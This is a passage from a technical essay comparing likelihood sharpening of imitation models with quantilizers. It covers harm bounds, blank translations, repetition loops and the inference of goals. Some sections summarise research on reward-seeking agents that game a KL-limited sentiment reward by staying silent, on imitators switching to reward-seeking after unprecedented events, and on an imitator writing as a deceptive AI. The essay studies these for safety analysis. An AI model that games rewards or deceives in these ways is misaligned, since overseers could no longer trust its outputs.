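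But changing the prompt can make a harmful answer the most probable one. Joshi and colleagues point out that, because the sampling is deterministic, a user who finds such a prompt can then get the harmful answer every time.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests the effect of flattening the distribution instead of sharpening it. It takes prompts that models answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding, and samples new answers at T = 2. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of those samples were harmful, depending on the model, so greedy decoding had left out a small share of harmful answers. Because the test includes only prompts with a harmless greedy answer, it can't show how often the greedy answer is the harmful one. The models had also been trained further after imitation.

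The same paper has a real example of a stock answer. Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, refused 91 harmful test prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Sharpening favours such uniform wording, as it did with Stewart's "I don't know". This helps safety here, but sharpening would also favour a harmful answer with a standard opening.

### How the limit weakens with length

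A language model generates text one token at a time, and the density ratios multiply across tokens. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.9 at each of 200 steps. Greedy decoding then produces a text whose probability under p is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. It produces that text every time, so the density ratio is about 1.4 billion. By the k/q rule, average harm could be 1.4 billion times what it was under p.

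Milder sharpening has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the remaining 10% at each step belongs to a single alternative token, the ratio after 200 tokens is about 120 million at T = 0.5 and about 80 at T = 0.9. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 can raise a token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.9 at each step. Its worst case after 200 tokens is therefore also 1.4 billion, even though each step is almost exactly a quantilizer.

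Quantilizers that choose repeatedly have this problem too. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten separate choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI mentions that Taylor's paper shows ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games. Applying q once, to the whole sequence, solves the problem. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks complete texts can make any text at most ten times as likely, whether the text has 20 tokens or 20,000.

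The limit on harm depends on the method of likelihood sharpening as well as the amount. Best-of-n on log p chooses among complete texts, so its limit of n holds at any length. Raising whole-text probabilities to a power gives no such fixed limit. Its effective quantile is at least the probability of the most probable text, but that probability usually shrinks as texts get longer.

The figure of 1.4 billion is a worst case. Harm would rise that much only if all the harm in p were in one exact text, so that changing a single word made it harmless. Real harm is seldom confined to one wording. A text that recommends a fraudulent fund has thousands of paraphrases that would each do about as much damage.

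When harm depends only on what a text recommends, we can group texts by recommendation. A group's density ratio is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their base probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them and is often far smaller. Suppose that texts recommending the index fund have 60% of the probability under p, and that the greedy text is one of them. The group's ratio is then 1/0.60, or about 1.67, and this ratio limits the harm from the recommendation, even though the exact text's ratio is still 1.4 billion.

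Harm could also add up token by token, as when each word has a small chance of being a slur. If the tokens are chosen independently, each token's expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and so does the total, however long the text is. This reasoning fails when the harm comes from a combination, such as dangerous instructions made up of individually harmless lines.

Neither assumption restores the general guarantee. Greedy decoding can still end up in a group that is rare under p. It does so with the stock answer that people give 1% of the time, where the group's ratio is 100. Sharpening can favour text unlike most of what people write, such as the repetitive passages that Holtzman and colleagues found among GPT-2's most probable texts. A useful limit for token-by-token sharpening therefore needs an assumption about how similar texts compare in harm, which the quantilizer's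 limit does not need.

### Is the imitator safe to begin with?

All of these limits are multiples of k, the average harm under p, so when k is large, even a small multiple of it is large. The relevant k is the average after the model has been given the prompt. A model trained on everything people write may be mostly harmless on average, but a rare prompt can make it imitate a kind of human writing that is much more harmful on average, and neither q nor T corrects for that.

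In his 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a base distribution p that comes from a model prompted to write as a good person would. A system that draws a single sample from p is about as capable as a random good person. It is unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under p. Prompting for an extremely capable person helps somewhat, but the model might then imitate a biologist whose very useful invention also makes it easier to engineer pandemics.

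Lowering q makes the system draw on less probable authors. It may write as a biologist more capable than any alive, as the same biologist having the best insight of her life, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, and that it offers little advantage over the model it samples from. It also takes a lot of computing power, since a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, or ten halvings of the options. He suspects that a larger model would be a better use of that computing power.

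One commenter objects that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter expects an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering.

Jermyn's main argument doesn't apply to sharpening, because sharpening has the opposite effect. If the brilliant biologist and the deceptive AI are both rare under p, lowering the temperature makes both less likely, so power and danger fall together. To get more power, the user has to change the prompt, and then Jermyn's point about asking for unusual capability applies as before.

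The reply about unsafe training distributions also applies here, perhaps with more force. A quantilizer with a sensible U can avoid a common bad habit that scores badly under U, but a sharpened imitator has no such check, so it repeats the habit more often than the people it learned from.

### Distance from an imperfect imitator

Even if the people being imitated behave safely, the imitator is only an estimate of their behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent that stays close to a learned imitator also stays close to the people's behavior. The agents it studies maximize a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator.

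They first show that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator is still an excellent copy by the measure that training minimizes, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does. The k/q limit has the same problem. If that action is the only harmful one, the person's average harm is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero, while the imitator's average harm is above zero.

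Sharpening helps in this case. At T = 0.5, the probability of the mistaken action falls from 1% to about 0.01%, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero. Hewitt recommends truncation for the same reason.

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper is about situations the imitator has never seen. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe how the person behaves and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the person well, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the second starts with roughly a billionth of the first one's weight. Data from before the event can't change that ratio, because both programs have predicted the same actions.

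A reward-seeking agent can wait for such an event and then behave as the second program does, with a total KL divergence of about 30 bits. More training data helps very little. It rules out the simplest events by making them precedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem describes an idealized system that no one can run, so it is uncertain how well it applies to real models.

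Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded them when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for a 256-token conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral gave a high probability to further silence.

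A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 nats, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of those four because its agent had earned much less reward.

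Measured by KL divergence, greedy decoding is no closer to p than these agents were. In the earlier 200-token example, its divergence from p is 200 × ln(1/0.9), or about 21 nats, slightly more than the larger budget. But the agents diverged from p by reaching an unlikely pattern that earned reward, while greedy decoding diverges by removing variation. KL divergence doesn't distinguish between these changes, so a small divergence is weak evidence that a reward-seeking agent is safe, and a large one is weak evidence that a sharpened imitator is dangerous.

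The theorem doesn't apply directly to sharpening, because it assumes an optimizer that looks for the unlikely switch. Cohen and colleagues write that simple, inhuman behaviours are fairly unlikely when sampling directly from the imitator, and that the danger comes from an agent with a reason to seek them out. Sharpening would usually make these behaviours even less likely. The silent teacher experiment suggests an exception. If a conversation has fallen into a simple pattern, repeating the pattern may be the most probable continuation. A greedy decoder would then keep repeating it, even where ordinary sampling might eventually produce something else. This is an inference from Mixtral's probabilities, since the experiment did not include greedy decoding.

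Unfamiliar situations also cause a problem that requires no reward. A low probability in p can mean that people rarely do something, or that the model doesn't know whether they would. A moderately high probability can hide the same ignorance. Suppose an imitator of a driver meets a new kind of junction and has two equally credible models of what the driver would do:

| | Accelerate | Stop | Slow down |
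|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, used as p | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding always accelerates, which raises the probability of accelerating to only 2.5 times its value under p, so the effective quantile is 0.40. But if the second model is correct, the imitator accelerates every time in a situation where the driver never would have.

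Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose an imitator that considers only the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. At the junction, that gives 0 for accelerating, 0.20 for stopping and 0 for slowing down. With the remaining probability of 0.80, the imitator asks the driver what to do. They prove that, with high probability, it asks less and less often, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

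That is a limit relative to the person, which neither a quantilizer nor a sharpened sampler has when p is only an estimate. The limit holds only if the true demonstrator is among the models considered, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The 2024 paper proposes using this cautious imitator as the base distribution for reward-seeking agents, but leaves open how to approximate one at the scale of a language model.

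## What does sharpening select when the output is a whole text?

The four investment plans were single choices, so there was only one way to raise their probabilities to a power. There are two ways to do this with whole texts. A sampler can sharpen each token's distribution as it writes, which is what lowering the temperature does. It can also raise the probability of every complete text to the power α and rescale once, so that the results sum to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls this second distribution the power distribution and describes it as a common misconception that lowering the temperature produces it.

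### Token by token or all at once

Suppose a text starts with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, so each complete text that starts with A has probability 0.06. Only one ending can follow B, so that text has probability 0.4. Let α = 2, which corresponds to T = 0.5.

Token-level sampling chooses the first token without taking into account what comes next. It squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, so it picks A 69% of the time. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of the eleven complete texts. The ten A texts come to 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, and the B text comes to 0.16, so a draw starts with B 82% of the time.

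| | Base distribution p | Token-level, T = 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten texts starting with A | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.184 |
| Each text starting with A | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| The text starting with B | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.816 |

Greedy decoding takes A and ends up with a text of probability 0.06, although the B text is more than six times as probable.

Karan and Du trace the difference to the order of two operations. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a token and then raises the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α first and adds afterwards. Its weight for a token v is therefore

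Σ p(text)^α = p(v)^α × Σ p(ending | v)^α

where both sums cover the texts that begin with v. Temperature sampling uses only p(v)^α. The other factor equals 1 when v has a single certain ending, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more endings. In the example it is 1 for B and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) works out this correction for every step of a text. The method samples a text at T = 1/α and, at each step, multiplies its weight by the sum of p^α over all possible next tokens. The sum is close to 1 when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, and close to 0 when the probability is spread thinly over many tokens. So compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution favours texts that never pass through a point where many continuations were plausible. Azizi and colleagues also prove that sampling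 at T = 1/α is the best starting point for a sampler that can't look ahead, because it is the only one for which the correction at a given step doesn't depend on which token is drawn.

The two methods agree if the model's uncertainty at each step doesn't depend on the text so far. Otherwise they can differ greatly. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had already proved that temperature sampling cannot reproduce the power distribution in general, even if the temperature changes at every step. In their counterexample, two first tokens are equally likely. One leads to two complete texts with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the other leads to two with probability 0.25 each. The first tokens remain equally likely at any temperature, but the power distribution with α = 2 gives the uneven pair a combined probability of 58%.

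Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, prove that token-level low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can be almost disjoint on texts of only two tokens. To illustrate their construction with our own numbers, suppose one first token has probability 1/11 and a single possible ending, while the other has probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely endings. Token-level sampling at T = 0.5 picks the rarer first token about 1% of the time, while the power distribution with α = 2 picks it about 99% of the time.

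This matters if we care more about what a text recommends than how it is worded. If N equally likely wordings of a recommendation share a total probability P, the power distribution gives the recommendation a weight of P^α / N^(α−1). With α = 2 and P fixed, doubling the number of wordings halves the weight. Greedy decoding had a similar fault in the example where three firms sold the same index fund under different names. But token-level sharpening penalizes variety only at the step where the options compete, while the power distribution also penalizes variety later in the text.

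### When the most probable text is a bad one

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences have around 60 heads. Each of them is less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

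A language model's most probable text can be unlike its usual output for the same reason, and it isn't guaranteed to be good. Suppose one bad output has 1% of the probability under p, and a million good outputs share the other 99% equally. Ordinary sampling gives a good output 99% of the time. With α = 2, the bad output's weight is 0.01² = 0.0001. Each good output has a probability of 0.00000099, so the weights of all million add up to about 0.00000098. After normalization, the bad output has about 99% of the probability.

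| α | Corresponding temperature | Bad output's share of the power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 99% |

The density ratio for the bad output is about 99, so the effective quantile is about 0.01. In the worst case, sharpening whole texts can therefore raise expected harm as much as a 0.01-quantilizer, even if the sharpening looks mild. The same effect occurred on a smaller scale with the stock answer that people gave 1% of the time, which had 9,900 alternatives instead of a million.

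The problem gets worse as the number of good outputs grows. If the good outputs are equally likely, the odds of sampling the bad one at α = 2 are roughly its squared probability times the number of good ones. With a trillion good texts, a bad text with a probability of one in a million would get half of the power distribution's probability. The number of reasonable texts grows very quickly with length, so on a long open-ended task a bad text can be extremely rare under the original distribution and still get most of the probability after sharpening.

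Token-level sharpening can make the same failure rarer or more common, depending on where the bad text diverges from the good ones. Suppose the bad output is a blank, which the model produces by ending the text at once. If all the good texts start with the same token, the first step is a choice between the blank at 0.01 and that token at 0.99, and sampling at T = 0.5 cuts the blank's probability to 0.01%. If the good texts start with a thousand equally likely tokens, each has a probability of only 0.00099. The blank's probability then rises to about 9% at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding returns the blank every time.

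### Blank translations

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem in practice. Their systems learned to imitate human translators and usually produced text by beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable few at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable complete translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search that finds it. A text's probability can't rise as words are added, so the search could drop any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one it had found.

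They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable translation | Blank outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
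| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search scored well because it failed to find these empty translations. Even with a beam of 100 candidates, it missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences, and the BLEU score fell as the beam grew.

A blank translation can be the most probable output because its probability involves only one prediction. If a model gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00002. A blank with a probability of 0.001 is over 40 times as probable. This should affect long sentences most, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was blank for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

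Ruling out blanks wasn't enough, because when exact search had to return at least a quarter as many tokens as the source sentence, many of its translations were only a little longer than that. But when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to match the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0 on the same sentences. Beam search wasn't given the right length, and the two tied when exact search had to match beam search's lengths. This comparison covered only the 48% of sentences where the slower search was practical, but it suggests that the worst failures came from comparing texts of different lengths, and that likelihood was a reasonable guide among translations of the same length.

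### Whose fault is a bad mode?

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the blanks as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the search for the most probable translation. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 ordinary samples for each sentence. Depending on the languages and the test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one blank among their samples. Those sentences had 1.2 blanks on average. Eikema and Aziz concede that a blank could well have been the most probable translation, but the model hardly ever produced one when sampled.

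The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and in the words and word pairs they used. Beam search usually gave shorter translations and differed more from human translations in these statistics. Its outputs were also often rare among the samples. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from outside the training domain, the beam search translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. Probability was spread so thinly on these sentences that all the distinct translations in 1,000 samples together accounted for less than 1% of the total. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is close to arbitrary, which they call the inadequacy of the mode.

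*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a later paper on language-model decoding, accepts that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but investigates what causes bad modes and whether mode-seeking methods can be useful despite them. There is evidence that bad modes come both from errors in the training data and from imperfect imitation. If one in a thousand translations in the training data were blank by mistake, a perfect imitator would reproduce that rate, and its mode would be blank for many long sentences. Eikema and Aziz cite a real case of this kind, in which the training data contained untranslated copies of the source sentence and wider beams returned more copies. Better imitation doesn't remove errors in the data, but it does reduce the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne found that a larger and better-tuned model had blank modes for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of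 the standard model.

Plain sampling did worse than beam search on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. Single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets, and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz scored slightly higher, at 28.8, with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples (30 in their case) and returns the one most similar to the others on average. A blank resembles almost none of the others, so it isn't chosen. Beam search still scored higher for English and German, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did better in the other languages.

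They also observe that looking for the mode is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with a utility of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Picking the most probable text therefore maximizes an expected utility, the chance of guessing word for word what a translator would have written. That is a sensible aim for a question with one short answer, but in translation it treats a good paraphrase as no better than an empty output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding lets a designer choose a different measure of similarity without retraining the model, just as a designer can choose a quantilizer's utility but not log p. As with best-of-n, the density ratio of minimum Bayes risk decoding can't exceed the number of draws, which is 30 here.

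### Loops, and a curve that turns down

Open-ended writing has no source sentence to suggest how long the text should be, and its most common failure is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step.

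| | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| T = 0.7 among the 40 most probable tokens | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |

At those perplexities, a 200-token greedy passage is about 10¹⁸³ times as probable under GPT-2 as a human passage of the same length. The high probability comes from the loop. Each time a phrase appeared, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of appearing again, and this held for nearly every phrase tested, including random ones. After a few repetitions, another is usually the most probable continuation. Beam search looped less often than greedy decoding, but mostly because its texts were shorter. When beam search kept 64 or more candidates on one prompt,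 GPT-2 stopped immediately, which is the equivalent of a blank translation in open-ended generation.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human writing by its nature avoids long runs of high-probability words, because people try not to state the obvious and a fully predictable sentence tells the reader very little. They therefore doubt that larger models with the same word-by-word training would stop producing loops and bland text. If they are right, these failures are only partly due to GPT-2's errors in imitating human writing, since even a good imitator would give its highest probabilities to texts that people had little reason to write.

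Zhang and colleagues measured how text quality changes across the full range of likelihood. They had GPT-2 continue prompts for exactly 30 tokens, so the bias towards short texts could not affect the result. In one part of the study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58 and fell above that. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' winning start to a football season, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 read like ordinary sports reporting, while one at −14 repeated the prompt's opening sentence.

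Less than 0.5% of the probability in their experiments lay above the turning point, so quality rose with likelihood over almost everything the imitator would normally write. This is good evidence for log p as a proxy, provided that selection stays mild. If a quantilizer ranks complete continuations by log p, the 1/q limit allows at most 5% of its outputs to come from beyond the turning point at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.005 all of them could. Best-of-n on log p would be similar, with under 5% of outputs coming from beyond the turning point for ten draws and up to 99% for a thousand.

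The power distribution doesn't limit its selection in this way, so Zhang and colleagues added a limit. They sampled complete texts from the power distribution and discarded any whose log-probability was above the cutoff. Even with the worst texts removed, this method did poorly in their human evaluation, and token-by-token methods such as top-p did better when quality mattered most. The rise in average ratings evidently wasn't enough to make ranking whole texts by likelihood a good way to write. They suggest that token-by-token methods may capture structure that the whole-text method misses.

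A related puzzle is why beam search works well with narrow beams. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) notes that most earlier work tried to explain why better search gives worse text. The paper instead looks to psycholinguistics to explain why a weak search like this one gives good text.

### Power sampling in newer models

These experiments used GPT-2 and translation systems from 2018 to 2020, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often a current model would loop or return a blank. Newer work on the power distribution mostly concerns mathematics, science and code, where whole-text sharpening has generally improved accuracy and hasn't pushed the outputs towards blanks.

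Nobody can add up p^α over every possible text, so Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately. They write a draft at low temperature, pick a random position, and rewrite everything after it. They accept or reject the rewrite according to the ratio of p^α for the two versions, adjusted for how likely the drafting method is to produce each. They extend the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites per block.

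On 500 competition mathematics problems, answers from the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling and 679 with this method. If shorter texts had a decisive advantage here, the answers should have become shorter. Karan and Du got their best accuracy at α = 4 and write that maximizing likelihood outright isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

Blanks may be absent because a mathematics problem narrows the range of sensible answers, so that each good text has more probability, or because the approximate sampler never finds the bad texts. In the example where the blank has a 1% chance and every good text starts with the same token, drafting at T = 0.25 would produce the blank about once in 100 million drafts, whereas the exact power distribution at α = 4 would return it almost every time. The sampler's errors may therefore keep blanks out of the output here, as beam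 search's errors did in translation.

Zhou and colleagues show that the rewriting can be local. A proof may depend on a method chosen near the beginning and carried out over many later tokens. If the choice comes at token 20 of 1,000, a random cut falls early enough to change it only 2% of the time, so most rewrites keep the method and change only details. Zhou and colleagues' sampler cuts more often where the model's uncertainty jumps, and it improved accuracy on their reasoning tests. Wider exploration therefore didn't expose a damaging mode on those tasks. But any sampler that gets closer to the power distribution also gets closer to whatever concentrated failures p contains, and open-ended writing leaves more room for them than mathematics does.

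### Is this Goodhart's law?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. The ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected fit this well. The researchers explicitly used log p as a stand-in for human judgement, and it tracked that judgement over the ordinary range but became a poor guide at the highest values. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) reports a milder sign of the same problem. It combines the power distribution with a second signal, based on how late in the network's layers the predictions settle. The gains were largest on the harder and less familiar problems, where likelihood alone did worst.

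These failures look unlike the usual examples of a gamed measure, such as the Coastrunners boat and the market-crash plan, which score well because of their results. A blank translation gets a high log p because there is only one token to predict, and a loop gets one because the earlier repetitions make the next one easy to predict. An elaborate plan to crash a market would usually need many specific steps that are hard to predict, each of which would lower its log p.

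That is a real difference in the kind of risk, but the concentrated-failure example applies equally to a dangerous text with a fixed wording. For example, a widely copied scam letter can be more probable than any one of a thousand different honest replies. A blank output can also do harm if the missing text was a warning.

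## Can sharpening bring out the goals of the people imitated?

The high probability of blank translations and loops has little to do with what people wanted. But many actions are common because they work. Most drivers brake at a red light because they want to arrive alive, and most chess players recapture after losing a piece because they want to win. If actions are common because they serve people's goals, an imitator that favours common actions also favours those goals, although nobody wrote them down. That would undermine the claim that low-temperature sampling optimises only for probability.

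### Noisily rational choice

Economists often assume that people are noisily rational, and so do researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. A noisily rational person usually picks good options but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. The standard formula is

p(a) = exp(κU(a)) / Z

Here U(a) is how much the person values the result of action a, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number κ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At κ = 0 she chooses at random, and as κ grows she comes closer to always taking the best option.

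An imitator that has learned p perfectly, and samples with exponent α, gives each action a probability proportional to

p(a)^α ∝ exp(ακU(a))

because Z^α is the same for every action and cancels. The sharpened imitator acts like someone with the same goals and α times the reliability. In the limit, greedy decoding maximizes the demonstrators' utility.

Suppose three actions have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and κ = 1. People choose them with probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Sampling at T = 0.5, without access to the utilities, changes these probabilities to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 and raises mean utility from 1.58 to 1.85.

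Taking logarithms gives log p(a) = κU(a) − log Z, so within a single choice, log p and the demonstrators' utility rank the actions in the same order. A quantilizer on log p would then be a quantilizer on what the demonstrators want, including preferences that Carey's designer leaves implicit, such as not wanting to wreck a market.

The result holds only when sharpening is applied to the unit that people choose between. In the earlier example with eleven texts, greedy decoding missed the most probable text. If noisily rational people with κ = 1 had chosen among those complete texts, they would value the missed text about 1.9 units of utility more than the one greedy decoding produced. The theory fits chess better because players choose one move at a time.

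### Habits get sharper too

People also do things because they are used to them. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a decision-maker with limited capacity to deliberate, who chooses action a with probability proportional to

Q(a) × exp(κU(a))

Here Q is the distribution over what the person would do without deliberating. If Q gives every action the same probability, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Ortega and colleagues derive the general formula by maximizing expected utility minus 1/κ times the KL divergence from Q. On this account, people already maximize expected utility with a KL penalty, and their habits are the base distribution.

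Sharpening an imitator of such people raises the whole product to the power α, which gives Q(a)^α × exp(ακU(a)). A person who deliberated α times as hard would choose in proportion to Q(a) × exp(ακU(a)), with her habits unchanged. The two can differ a great deal when the habitual action is a poor one:

| | Utility | Habit Q | People, κ = 1 | Their imitator at T = 0.5 | People, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
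| Worst action | 0 | 0.90 | 0.711 | 0.921 | 0.348 |
| Middle action | 1 | 0.08 | 0.172 | 0.054 | 0.229 |
| Best action | 2 | 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.423 |
| Mean utility | | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.07 |

People who deliberate twice as hard more than double their mean utility, while the sharpened imitator does slightly worse than habit alone. Lowering the temperature further doesn't help. Greedy decoding picks the action with the largest κU(a) + log Q(a), so the habit term never drops out, and in this example it picks the worst action every time.

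In one illustration by Ortega and colleagues, the decision-maker draws options from Q and inspects them until one is good enough. A higher κ requires a longer search. Lowering the temperature adds no inspection, so it can only use the deliberation people had already done when they produced the data.

The habit term also explains why the index fund became less probable when three firms sold it under different names. Ortega and colleagues show that dividing an option into equivalent parts needn't affect their decision-maker, because the division also splits Q. Sharpening raises each part of Q to the power α separately, so the parts together get less weight than the undivided option would.

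### The four plans again

In the four-plan example, the more a plan earns, the fewer investors choose it, so the index fund is the most popular. If the investors were noisily rational about money and had no habits, crashing the market would be their most common plan. One explanation is that they also care about things like the law, other people's savings and their own free time. The index fund may then be the best plan for them, in which case greedy decoding serves their goals by choosing it.

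Even so, those goals may not suit the person using the imitator. People avoid the researched portfolio partly because it takes weeks of tedious work. Tedium is no obstacle for software, but an imitator of these investors still tends to avoid that portfolio. Sharpening strengthens this tendency, so a user who would have liked the researched portfolio gets the index fund.

The other explanation is habit. If κ is 0.5 per unit of money, the observed probabilities imply that habit favours the index fund over the researched portfolio by about 74 to 1. Sharpening to T = 0.5 squares that ratio, and also squares the factor that comes from the people's interest in money.

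We can't tell from the probabilities alone which explanation is right. They determine only the sum κU(a) + log Q(a), and any division of that sum into goals and habits fits the data equally well. To find out whether sharpening serves a goal, we have to measure the results separately.

### When people want different things

An imitator usually learns from many people, whose goals may conflict. Suppose it has learned from letters to a town council about an empty lot. Of the writers, 60% want a car park and 40% want a playground. Everyone values their favourite at 2, the other side's favourite at 0, and a shared plan with some of each at 1.5. If all of them are noisily rational with κ = 3, the letters ask for the three options with these probabilities:

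| | Average utility | Base distribution p | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Playground | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shared plan | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

The shared plan has the highest average utility, but sharpening halves its probability. A single noisily rational person who held the average of everyone's goals would choose it 65% of the time. A mixture of people with different goals doesn't behave like such a person, so sharpening it brings out the more common goal rather than a compromise.

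The first choice also affects the rest of the letter. In this example, a letter that opens by asking for a car park has a 99.8% probability of coming from the larger group, so the imitator goes on writing as a member of that group. But greedy decoding favours the larger group only if its members act alike. If they had split their requests evenly among ten sites, as the index fund's buyers split among three firms, greedy decoding would produce a request for a playground.

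### Independent and shared mistakes

People do what they believe will serve their goals, but they can be wrong. Suppose that in some chess position, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among twelve weaker moves, so that each weaker move has a probability of 5%. At T = 0.5, the imitator plays the best move 84% of the time, and with greedy decoding it always does.

Suppose that 40% of the players still find the best move, but 50% fall for one tempting blunder and the rest split evenly between two other moves. At T = 0.5 the imitator blunders 60% of the time, and greedy decoding blunders every time. Sharpening makes mistakes rarer when people make them independently, but it makes a widely shared mistake more common.

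In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (not the group that measured text quality) turn this into a theory of when an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. They treat low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people in the data. At T = 1, a perfect imitator of a pool of people can't beat the best person in it, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best person if and only if greedy decoding would.

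One of their cases involves specialists. Suppose two players each know the right move in a different half of all positions and pick at random among ten moves in the other half, so each is right 55% of the time. In the pooled data, the right move in any position has a probability of 0.55 and each of the nine others has 0.05. Ordinary sampling from this distribution is right 55% of the time, while greedy decoding is always right because it picks the most probable move.

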